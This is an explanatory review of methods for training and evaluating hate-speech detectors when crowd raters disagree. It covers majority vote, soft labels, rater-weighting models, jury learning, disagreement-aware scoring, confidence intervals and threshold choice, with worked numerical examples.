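*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what happens to a detector trained on majority-vote labels. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the training posts.

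The researchers trained BERT, an older language model, in three ways. One version learned from the majority vote. Another learned from soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer, so a two-to-one split becomes 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the predictions.

| Trained on | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong |
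|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Each rater separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

The last column covers only posts on which raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive". All three versions had an overall accuracy of about 69%, which does not show the gap between agreed and disputed posts.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't recover what majority vote discards, so researchers have to fix the problem when they collect the labels. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they scored all three versions against the majority vote. When raters split two to one on a post, one of the three chosen at random matches the majority only 67% of the time. A detector that matches it 58% of the time is close to that, and one that reproduced the dissenting rater's label would lose points.

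The raters had also highlighted the words behind each label, which gives some idea of why they disagreed. Among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% had highlights that overlapped by at least half. These raters were apparently reacting to the same words and using different thresholds for hate speech. But two people may highlight the same slur even though one of them misread how the poster used it, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three raters per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

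A detector trained on majority votes had an average confidence of 71% in its wrong answers about these posts, so a platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss many of these errors. The version trained on each rater's labels was less accurate, but its confidence scores better indicated when it was wrong.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that estimates each post's true label and each rater's reliability together. For hate speech, it works like this:

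1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each post's true label.
2. For each rater, calculate how often they answer "hateful" on posts that the current guess marks as hateful, and how often on posts it marks as harmless.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each post is hateful.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step multiplies the prior odds, which come from how common hateful posts are, by one factor for each rater:

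odds that a post is hateful = prior odds × the product, over its raters, of [P(rater's label if hateful) ÷ P(rater's label if harmless)]

Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time call a post harmless, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it hateful. With even prior odds, the odds that the post is hateful are (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), or about 8.4 to 1. The post is therefore 89% likely to be hateful, although most of the raters called it harmless.

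This method works well if each post has one true label and raters make mistakes independently. But it has no outside source of truth, so it judges raters' reliability by their agreement with an emerging consensus. Suppose a member of a targeted group flags 90% of the posts that the consensus treats as hateful. She also flags half of those it treats as harmless, because she recognises coded insults that others miss. Her "hateful" label multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. A typical rater who also flags 90% of the "hateful" posts but only 10% of the "harmless" ones multiplies the odds by 9, so the method treats her as less reliable because she recognises insults that others don't.

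The method therefore gives more influence to raters who usually agree with the consensus, and it treats a minority's shared view as error. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, object that this method and its successors aim to recover a "correct" label. The objection is decisive if raters were giving their own reactions. If they were applying a written rule, a correct label usually exists, and the method is a reasonable way to reduce the influence of careless work, unless most raters misread the rule in the same way.

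### Separating the post from the rater

Raters who apply different standards can both be consistent. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built a model around this idea, using a statistical approach from educational testing. They had 11,143 American crowd workers answer ten questions about comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, 50,070 comments in all. The model combines the answers into a score on a scale that runs from supportive speech, through neutral remarks, to calls for genocide:

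log [P(rating k) ÷ P(rating k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the comment's hate score, δ is how hard it is for any comment to get a high rating on that question, and τ is how hard it is to move up from rating k − 1 to rating k. The rater's reluctance to see hate is α, which Kennedy and colleagues call "severity"; a high value lowers the odds of a high rating. Each rater rated 26 comments, six of them from a reference set, so that the model could compare people who had otherwise rated different comments.

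On a yes-or-no question with δ and τ set to zero, a reluctant rater (α = 1) answers "yes" for a comment with a score of 1 half the time, while a sensitive rater (α = −1) does so 88% of the time. The two can therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

The model also corrects for who rated a comment. If two comments each get "yes" from half of their raters, but one had only reluctant raters and the other only sensitive ones, majority vote treats them the same. The model gives them scores of 1 and −1, so an average rater would say "yes" to the first 73% of the time and to the second 27%.

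Kennedy and colleagues' model corrects for each rater's strictness, so nobody can gain influence by flagging everything or nothing. But the pool's typical standard becomes the reference point, which is a problem if a group is stricter than average for good reason. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than otherwise similar people to call a comment toxic. The model would treat that difference as a trait of the raters and subtract it, even if they flagged more comments because they recognised more hate.

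A single number per rater also can't describe someone whose standard depends on the topic, such as a conservative who is lenient about anti-Black posts but strict about swearing. Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit to remove poor-quality raters, but a sincere rater with an unusual pattern might also fit badly.

The scores were 94% reliable, which means that the data separated comments and raters well. The scores could still be wrong because, as Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge, raters can agree on a biased judgment. A platform would also have to choose the score above which it removes a comment.

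### Predicting every rater

Because most raters never see most posts, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used a model to predict how each rater would label a post. They trained it on the 27,665 Gab posts and the labels from their 18 raters. The model has shared layers that process the text and a separate output layer for each rater. For a new post, it makes 18 predictions and takes a majority vote.

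F1 rose to 0.595, from 0.573 for a model trained directly on majority votes, and training took only about two minutes longer. The gain came from fewer false positives, which raised precision from 0.50 to 0.59, though more misses lowered recall from 0.69 to 0.60. Many of the avoided false positives contained slurs or the names of social groups.

The spread of the predictions is useful as well. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure it as:

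uncertainty = ("hateful" predictions × "harmless" predictions) ÷ (all predictions)²

Uncertainty is 0.25, the maximum, when 18 raters split evenly, and 0.05 when only one dissents. It averaged 0.17 when the verdict differed from the real majority vote and 0.05 when the two matched. It also tracked real disagreement better than the usual confidence scores did.

All 18 raters now have an equal say on every post, including those they never read. This gives more influence to someone who labelled a few hundred posts and less to someone who labelled ten thousand. A small group gains nothing, because the final step is still a majority vote. If applied perfectly, this method would always label the post in the earlier example "not hateful", since only 36.5% of the pool would flag it. The individual predictions remain available, though, so a platform can combine them in some other way.

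The approach needs many labels from each rater. On an emotion dataset with 82 raters, some of whom had labelled fewer than 100 posts, it beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, tested it on part of Kennedy and colleagues' data, where more than 2,000 raters had each labelled very few comments. Its F1 for predicting individual labels was 0.61, against 0.73 for a model that used a combination of each rater's demographic traits.

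Zhang and Çöltekin take this as evidence that rich combinations of traits explain people's views. The gain may instead come from recognising individual raters, since nearly all the raters in their test data were also in the training data, and a combination of seven traits may identify one person. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found that a similar gain in their own experiment came from recognising individuals.

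### Splitting raters into camps

If raters fall into a few opposed camps, a researcher can model the camps instead of each person. In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) tried every way of dividing a dataset's raters into two groups and kept the most polarised split, in which raters agreed within groups and disagreed between them. They took a majority vote within each group and trained one detector on each set of votes. They also built an "inclusive" detector that flags a post if either detector does.

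| Dataset | Ordinary detector: precision | Ordinary detector: recall | Inclusive detector: precision | Inclusive detector: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (English) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Racism (English) | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Homophobia (Italian) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The inclusive detector missed far fewer hateful posts and had a higher F1 on all three datasets. It also produces more false positives, because whichever group is stricter about a post decides the outcome. The racism figures are unreliable because the dataset has only 100 racist tweets, about 20 of which would be in the test set.

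It is also doubtful that the groups are real, since the members of each may have nothing in common. Akhtar and colleagues hoped the groups would reflect raters' backgrounds, but had no way to check. Five volunteers labelled the Italian tweets, and there are 15 ways to divide five people into two groups. One of the 15 will look the most polarised even if everyone answers at random. In the racism data, agreement within the two groups was 0.22 and 0.25, hardly different from the 0.23 among all the raters.

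With hundreds of raters, it becomes impossible to try every way to split the raters into groups. Belay and colleagues instead calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the posts both had labelled, then used a standard clustering method to group raters who tended to agree. They report that this worked better than majority vote or modelling each rater individually on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering emotion and sentiment as well as hate speech.

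Giving each cluster one vote shifts influence towards people in small clusters. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, 11 raters formed clusters of three, three and five, so a member of a three-person cluster would have more influence than a member of the five-person one. But Belay and colleagues scored the results against majority-vote labels, so they showed that grouping raters helps predict the majority label, not that it preserves other raters' views.

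### Predicting the targeted group

The methods described so far don't consider whom a post attacks. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system that does, reasoning that the people a post targets are usually well placed to judge whether it harms them. One model identifies the groups a post may harm. A second predicts how each rater would score the post from 0 to 4, using the text, the rater's demographics and their answers to a short survey about their online experience. The system then uses the predictions for raters who belong to one of the identified groups.

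On Kumar and colleagues' survey, a model that took into account who the raters were predicted the average rating from members of the targeted group with a typical error of 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who they were. For posts that those members found at least somewhat offensive, the error was 0.80, compared with 0.96.

The targeted group's judgments get more weight only if the first model identifies the group. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the list of groups was exactly right 58% of the time and at least partly right 81% of the time. An error can reverse the verdict. In the earlier example, the system would use the 80% figure for how many people call the post hateful if it named the right group, but the 30% figure if it named another. The survey also recorded how important religion was to each rater but not which religion they followed, so the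 system couldn't look up what Muslims or Jews thought of a post about them.

A group's average rating hides the disagreement within it. Fleisig and colleagues try to limit this by predicting how much members will differ, and they cut the error in that prediction by 28%. They warn against treating a group as having a single opinion and against using predictions in place of real members. They suggest using their system to find posts where the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and sending those posts to people.

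The model may have learned less about groups than it seems. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so a full set of answers usually identified a single rater. But a version given only a rater's race, the social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem predicted ratings about as well as one given all the demographic details. If that holds elsewhere, researchers could ask raters fewer intrusive questions.

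### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let whoever runs the detector choose whose judgments count. Their system is named after the twelve-person American jury, but its jurors are simulations of real raters and don't deliberate. It also uses Kumar and colleagues' survey, and it reaches a verdict in four steps.

1. **Choosing the seats.** A moderator decides what kind of person fills each of the twelve seats, for example four Black women, four white men and four people of any background. The seats can depend on the post, so that a comment about women's rights gets more women.
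2. **Predicting each juror.** A model predicts how every rater in the dataset would score the comment from 0 to 4. It works like a film recommendation service, combining what it has learned about the text, about the individual rater and about the groups the rater belongs to.
3. **Repeated sampling.** The system draws raters at random to fill the seats and averages their twelve predicted scores. It does this 100 times, with different people each time.
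4. **Taking the median.** The verdict is the middle value of those 100 averages. A comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic".

In symbols, with ŷ as a juror's predicted score:

verdict = median, over 100 juries, of [(ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷ₁₂) ÷ 12]

Using the median of the averages protects the verdict from a few bad predictions. If five juries had averages of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.6, the median would be 0.9 and the comment would stay up. The mean would be 1.2, and the comment would be removed because of one odd jury.

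The system also shows what share of the juries reached each verdict, and it can search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the outcome. Both are useful because a median alone doesn't distinguish a close call from a unanimous one. In the earlier example, the verdict depends almost entirely on who assigns the seats. If the targeted group gets two of the twelve seats, close to its share of the pool, 11% of juries would have a majority for "hateful". With six seats, 53% would, and another 25% would tie.

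Gordon and colleagues tested the jury learning model's predictions on comments outside its training data. Its typical error for an individual's rating was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer per comment. A version given the raters' demographic groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The standard classifier did much worse for Black raters (1.12) than for white raters (0.87). Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 for Black raters and 0.60 for white raters.

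They then recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. Most of the moderators wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised the groups that the sample comments targeted. The typical error for the people these moderators seated was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. On average, a moderator's jury changed 13.6% of the verdicts. The changes were concentrated among contentious comments. Two random raters disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37% about the rest.

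The 13.6% reflects a change of model as well as a change of jury. The moderators' juries used the new model, while the verdicts they replaced came from the standard classifier. The new model was more accurate even without a change of raters. When it predicted the average rating of the ten people who had rated a comment, its error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the classifier. Some verdicts would therefore have changed even if every jury had mirrored the dataset. Running the new model with juries like that, as a baseline, would have isolated the effect of who was on the jury. The study shows that the changed verdicts were closer to what the chosen people would say, but it doesn't establish that they were better.

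Whoever chooses the jurors gains the most influence. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose racist jurors, by accident or on purpose, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They want platforms to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. That would make the choice of people much easier to challenge than it is with majority vote, but it wouldn't reveal whether the simulated jurors answer as the real ones would.

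### How well models predict dissenters

A platform that gives seats to people who are usually outvoted needs predictions that are accurate for those people. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They gave each rater a disagreement score: the share of a text's other raters who chose a different answer, averaged over the texts that rater labeled. Then they checked whether the algorithms made larger errors for raters with higher scores.

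Squared error rose by 2.5% of its maximum possible value for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. With yes-or-no labels, that is 2.5 more wrong predictions per 100. On a scale from 0 to 4, like the one jury learning uses, a typical error of 1 point would grow to about 1.2. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

The test included five versions of the approach with an output for each rater, but not jury learning, and none of the tested algorithms used demographics. Still, jury learning also fills gaps in its data on one person with data from similar people, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it could rely too much on those people. Their similar error rates for Black and white raters don't rule this out, because a model can be accurate for a group on average and still predict that its dissenting members agree with the rest more than they do.

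Part of the effect may not be unfair to anyone, because people who click at random often disagree with others and no algorithm can predict their labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't separate careless raters from sincere dissenters, so the penalty for sincere dissenters could be smaller or larger than the average.

Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected larger errors for people who had labelled fewer texts, but found no significant effect. They compared raters within the same dataset, while Zhang and Çöltekin, whose result seems to contradict theirs, compared methods on data where nearly everyone had given few labels.

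Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset builders who want accurate predictions to write guidelines that increase agreement. This advice makes sense when the labels apply a policy. If the purpose is to learn what different people think, such guidelines would improve the predictions by removing the differences the predictions were supposed to capture.

Predicting jurors' labels is most useful for live moderation, where nobody can ask twelve people about each of several million posts. A test set is small enough for evaluators to ask people directly. At DIVE's rate of about 45 cents a rating, labels from five members of the targeted group would cost $2.25 a post, or $2,250 for 1,000 posts, before recruitment fees. Evaluators who used simulated jurors for the gold labels instead would be testing one model against another's predictions, which are likely to be least accurate for the people whom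 majority vote already leaves out.

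## Scoring a detector when raters disagree

Suppose a detector flags 30 of 100 posts, and two groups of raters each label all 100. Group A calls 30 posts hateful, including 25 that the detector flagged. Group B calls 20 hateful, including 12 that the detector flagged. The last column of the table pools the two groups' labels, so each post counts twice.

| | By group A's labels | By group B's labels | Pooled |
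|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5 ÷ 70 = 7.1% | 18 ÷ 80 = 22.5% | 23 ÷ 150 = 15.3% |
| Miss rate | 5 ÷ 30 = 16.7% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 13 ÷ 50 = 26% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 74% | 82% |

By group B's labels, the detector gets more than a quarter of the posts wrong and misses two in five of the hateful ones. A pooled accuracy of 82% hides this, and majority vote would hide even more. If most of the raters came from group A and agreed with each other, A's labels would become the gold labels and the detector would score 90%.

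No detector could satisfy both groups completely. Group A objects to 25 of the 30 flagged posts and group B to only 12, so they disagree about at least 13 of them. By the same reasoning, they disagree about at least three of the other 70. Any verdict on those 16 posts is wrong by one group's labels. This detector makes 36 errors, 10 by A's labels and 26 by B's. Even the best detector would make at least 16, though it could divide them more evenly between the groups.

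### Separating slips from real disagreement

Some disagreement comes from raters who misread a post or would answer differently tomorrow. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove these slips before scoring a detector. They define a rater's stable answer as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same post many times with no memory of earlier answers. Their method has four steps:

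1. Find out how often raters contradict themselves on posts they labelled twice, and use that to estimate how often they slip.
2. Subtract the expected slips from each post's labels, which gives an estimate of how many raters hold each stable answer.
3. Draw at least ten stable answers per post from those estimates to make a new test set.
4. Compare the detector's verdict with every one of those answers, using any ordinary measure.

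For yes-or-no labels, a rater's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. If *s* is the slip rate and *r* is the share of repeated labels that contradict each other, then r = 2s(1 − s), and the first two steps use these formulas:

s = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

stable share = (observed share − s) ÷ (1 − 2s)

In one set of disputed comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%. If six raters in ten called such a comment toxic, the stable share is (0.6 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The correction enlarges the majority but leaves a large minority who really disagree.

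Gordon and colleagues applied this to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, which included 100,696 repeated labels. In 2021, the best published detector had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on this task. The researchers report a disagreement-adjusted figure of 0.73 for a hypothetical detector that always gives the majority's answer. Under the usual method, that detector would score a perfect 1. A real detector that they trained scored 0.973 under the usual method and 0.726 after the adjustment.

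Those detectors are long out of date, but the imaginary detector's score depends only on the raters. A newer system that gave the majority's answer every time would get the same 0.73. Its recall would be only 0.49, because about half of the stable "toxic" answers concern comments that most raters considered harmless. Gordon and colleagues ran the same test on a task with clearer answers, working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, and the imaginary detector was still 99.7% accurate.

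The 0.73 limit applies to yes-or-no verdicts. A detector that gives graded scores could have a higher AUC. Take three posts that 90%, 40% and 0% of raters call toxic. A detector that flags only the first has an AUC of 0.82 against the individual labels. A detector that scores them 0.9, 0.4 and 0 has an AUC of 0.91, because it also ranks the disputed post above the harmless one. But a platform that must either remove a post or leave it up has to choose a threshold to use the extra information in the ranking.

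### How far to trust the noise estimate

The adjusted score depends a lot on the slip rate. The imaginary detector's AUC was 0.70 with no correction for slips and 0.81 with another estimate of the slip rate, based on how well a model could predict each rater's answers from those of similar raters.

To check the method, the researchers found 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most frequent answer as their stable one. Correcting for slips closed about a third of the gap between the uncorrected AUC and the value calculated from those stable answers.

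Because few people had labelled any comment more than twice, Gordon and colleagues assumed that comments with similar levels of disagreement had similar slip rates, whoever the raters were. They also assumed that raters answer afresh each time. If people remember their first answer, they will contradict themselves less, and the method will count too much of the disagreement as real. The method also treats a verdict against someone's stable answer as an error, even if that person would have accepted either verdict.

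Small groups face a more serious problem, because the method treats any answer rarer than the slip rate as a slip. Suppose 10% of raters, all from the targeted group, recognise a coded insult in a post, and the slip rate for such posts is 12%. The formula gives their answer a negative share, which the method rounds up to zero, so the answer disappears from the test set even if all of them would repeat it every time.

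Repeated labels from each group would fix this, since a group that gives the same answer twice isn't slipping, but evaluators would need many of them. If raters contradict themselves on 25% of repeated posts, 100 repeats put the slip rate between 9% and 21%, while 1,000 narrow it to between 13% and 17%. The repeated posts should include plenty of disputed ones, because people probably waver most on those. Asking some raters a third time would also let evaluators check the correction on their own data.

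### Scoring against one rater at a time

Evaluators can also compare a detector with each rater separately and average the scores, without correcting for slips. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, prove that when there is no objective right answer, this average is an unbiased estimate of how often people would agree with the detector. Scoring against the majority vote generally gives a biased estimate. If 60% of people consider every post in a test hateful, a detector that flags everything agrees with 60% of them, but it would score 68% against the majority vote of five random raters and about 98% against the majority vote of 101.

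Majority vote can rank the worse detector first. Suppose 55% of raters call 60 disputed posts hateful and 95% call 40 clear ones hateful. Detector X flags only the disputed posts, and detector Y flags only the clear ones.

| | Matches the majority vote | Average agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 60% | 35% |
| Detector Y | 40% | 65% |

X wins on majority vote by getting the close calls right, though it misses every post that nearly everyone finds hateful.

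When raters are instead applying a written rule with a correct answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against the correct labels where these exist, which for a platform means labels its policy team has checked. If raters mislabel 10% of posts, a perfect detector will score 90% against their labels, but so could a detector that is right only 80% of the time and repeats all of the raters' mistakes. The researchers still see a case for averaging over raters if a platform considers errors on obvious posts worse than errors on borderline ones, because averaging penalizes errors on obvious posts more.

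Evaluators can calculate false positives and misses this way by counting fractions of posts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* did this as a check on its main results, using each post's estimated probability of being hateful. A flagged post with a soft label of 70% adds 0.7 to the hits and 0.3 to the false positives. The same post adds 0.7 to the misses if the detector leaves it up.

### The highest score a single verdict can reach

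On a post that splits raters 60 to 40, no verdict can agree with more than 60% of them. The ceiling for a whole test set is the average size of the larger camp:

highest possible agreement = average, over posts, of max(share saying "hateful", share saying "harmless")

If raters split 95 to 5 on 80 posts and 60 to 40 on another 20, the ceiling on agreement is 88%. A detector that agrees with raters 84% of the time is then only 4 points below the best possible result. In the opening example, the ceiling is at most 92%, because any set of verdicts will contradict at least 16 of the 200 group labels.

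Small panels make the highest score a detector could achieve look too high. When the public is evenly divided on a post, either verdict matches 50% of people, but the majority verdict in a panel of three matches an average of 75% of the panel. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using half of the raters to choose the best verdict for each post and the other half to score it.

Detectors disagree with the majority vote much more often on disputed posts, as those trained on HateXplain did. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on four datasets of hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive language. On the most disputed items, the 14 best systems disagreed with the majority vote 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

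Resnick and colleagues suggest "rater equivalence" as a way to judge whether a detector is good enough to use, which a ceiling doesn't show. Rater equivalence is the smallest number of human raters whose combined labels would predict another rater's label as well as the detector does. For a platform that now relies on one moderator per post, a rater equivalence of two would suggest that the detector predicts another rater's label better than a single moderator does. The comparison is fair only if the human labels are combined well, since a poor method of combining them makes the detector look better.

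### Scores against soft labels

Some detectors predict what share of raters would call a post hateful. To test such a prediction, researchers compare it with the soft label. For years, the usual measure was cross-entropy, where *q* is the share of raters who chose each answer and *p* is the predicted share:

cross-entropy = −[q(hateful) × ln p(hateful) + q(harmless) × ln p(harmless)]

A simpler measure, Manhattan distance, adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. The table compares the two measures on a post that 60% of raters call hateful.

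| Predicted share | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.6 |

Under cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores 0.67 here but would score 0 on a post that all raters agreed about, so results from datasets with different amounts of disagreement aren't comparable. Cross-entropy also penalises the 90% prediction more than the 30% prediction, though both are 30 points off and only the 90% prediction agrees with the majority.

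Jensen–Shannon divergence is an alternative that also compares two sets of shares, but it gives the same result whichever set comes first and has a fixed maximum. For ratings on a scale, Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones, so when everyone answered 4, a prediction of 5 gets a smaller penalty than a prediction of 1. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) also lists entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is uncertain about the same items people disagree about.

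The choice of measure can change which detector scores higher. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on HateXplain, where each post has three raters. On ordinary F1, a detector trained on majority votes scored 0.70 and one trained on soft labels scored 0.68. On a version of F1 that uses the share of raters who chose each label, the majority-vote detector scored 0.61 and the soft-label detector scored 0.70. The two detectors also learned from raters' highlighted words in different ways, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Muscato and colleagues warn that soft measures are unstable when each post has few labels.

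### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The 2025 competition in the same series, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), asked teams to predict the soft label for each item and, as a separate task, each rater's answer. To score the soft labels, the organizers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for scales. They scored predictions for individual raters by the share of wrong answers or, on scales, by the average distance from the rater's answer as a fraction of the scale.

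Fifteen teams took part. None of the four datasets was about hate speech, so the results mainly show how well the methods work. In the table, 0 is a perfect score, and the baseline always gives the most common answer or set of shares from the training data. Scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Dataset | Raters | Soft labels: best system | Soft labels: baseline | Individual raters: best system | Individual raters: baseline |
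|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one text implies another | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The systems did best on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled nearly everything and explained their answers. The irony dataset is probably the closest to ordinary hate speech data, with yes-or-no labels from a large pool of raters, about five per item. On that dataset, only the winning team predicted individual raters' answers significantly better than the baseline, and it still got 29% of them wrong.

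The system's soft labels were off by about 21 percentage points on average. Much of that error may come from the small panels. If 30% of all possible raters would call a reply ironic, the share in a random panel of five would differ from 30% by 17 points on average. A better system might therefore hardly improve the score.

The three best teams predicted each rater's answer first and then combined the predictions into a soft label. The overall winner gave a language model examples of the rater's earlier answers, which helped a lot. Adding demographics made almost no difference, though nationality and ethnicity did help another team's smaller model. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't measure how well any system would predict a new rater's answers.

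### The right split and the wrong group

A detector can predict a soft label perfectly and still be wrong about every rater. Suppose three Muslim raters call a post hateful and three other raters call it harmless, so the soft label is 50% hateful. A detector that predicts the opposite judgment for each rater also gives a soft label of 50%. Its Manhattan distance is 0, but its error rate on individual raters is 100%.

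In one of the 2023 datasets, three Muslim immigrants in Britain and a control group of three others labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever all three raters in one group disagreed with all three in the other, the Muslim raters saw hate and the control group didn't. A platform using only the soft label would treat such a tweet the same as one where the three votes for hate came from both groups. Six raters are too few to represent Muslims or anyone else, but the example shows why evaluators should compare predictions with the share of hate votes in each group as well as the overall share.

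### Reporting the worst group

An evaluation should report the error rates for the group the detector serves worst. In the opening example, that is group B on both measures, but another detector could have the most misses for one group and the most false positives for another. Reporting only the gap between groups isn't enough, because a developer could close it by making the detector worse for group A.

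The worst result among many groups will also look bad by chance. If a detector misses 20% of the posts that each of ten groups considers hateful, and the evaluator has 50 such posts per group, the highest of the ten measured miss rates will be about 29% on average. Evaluators should therefore choose the groups before they see the results and give an interval for each one. They should also say how large a difference they would consider unfair.

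### Intervals that count posts and raters

Most confidence intervals treat the posts as a sample and the raters as fixed. But a different set of raters would also have changed the score, and adding posts doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of raters.

The bootstrap, a standard method that resamples the data, can take both into account:

1. Draw posts at random from the test set, putting each back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original.
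2. Draw raters from each group in the same way, and keep all the labels that each one gave to the chosen posts.
3. Recalculate every group's error rates.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The second step matters because a strict rater is strict on every post. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) compared keeping each rater's labels together with drawing new raters for each post. They simulated a good model and one with 30% of its answers changed at random, then tested whether the difference in accuracy was statistically significant. With 5,000 labels based on DICES, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each post and 0.045 when they kept each rater's labels together. With 20% of the answers changed, 25,000 labels were enough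 to find a significant difference when they drew new raters for each post, but 50,000 weren't enough when they kept each rater's labels together.

In many datasets, including the survey by Kumar and colleagues, each small team of raters labels its own batch of posts. Evaluators using the bootstrap should then draw whole batches first, then posts and raters within them. On that survey, this raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500. These figures are rough because Pandita and colleagues had to simulate larger pools of raters by reusing limited ones. The bootstrap also can't make up for a panel of only five raters, because it keeps drawing the same people.

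### Choosing a threshold when the platform must act

However carefully evaluators score disagreement, a platform still has to decide what to do with each post. If a detector predicts the share of people who would call a post hateful, and the platform can say how bad each kind of error is, the best threshold follows:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

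A platform that considers a miss three times as bad as a false positive should flag a post once the predicted share of raters who would call it hateful passes 25%. It also has to decide which raters to count. If 80% of a targeted group and 36.5% of the whole pool would call a post hateful, a 50% threshold removes the post only if the platform uses the group's share.

The platform should look at each group's errors at several thresholds, using different posts from those in the final test. The detector from the opening example might give these results:

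| Threshold | Posts flagged | Group A: false positives | Group A: misses | Group B: false positives | Group B: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 | 1.4% | 43.3% | 11.3% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 7.1% | 16.7% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 22.9% | 3.3% | 33.8% | 10.0% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 prevents most misses for group B, but the detector then flags a third of the posts that B considers harmless. No threshold in the table gives B error rates as low as A's at 0.5. To close that gap, the developers would need a detector that ranks posts more as group B does, but that detector could be less accurate for A.

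When the groups are likely to disagree, platforms can also take a milder step than removal, such as adding a warning or sending the post to a moderator. Human review won't settle every case. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon says any decision will make some people unhappy and asks whether there is "a better way to think about whom you are making unhappy".

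### A results table for a report

The table below extends the opening example to 1,000 posts and 25 raters per group, scored one rater at a time at a threshold of 0.5. All the figures are invented. The ceiling for all raters is lower than 92% because members of the same group now also disagree with each other.

| Measure | All raters | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that were "hateful" | 25% | 30% | 20% |
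| False positive rate (95% interval) | 15.3% (12–19%) | 7.1% (3–12%) | 22.5% (18–27%) |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 26% (19–33%) | 16.7% (9–24%) | 40% (31–49%) |
| Average agreement with the detector | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| Highest agreement any single verdict could reach | 88% | 94% | 91% |
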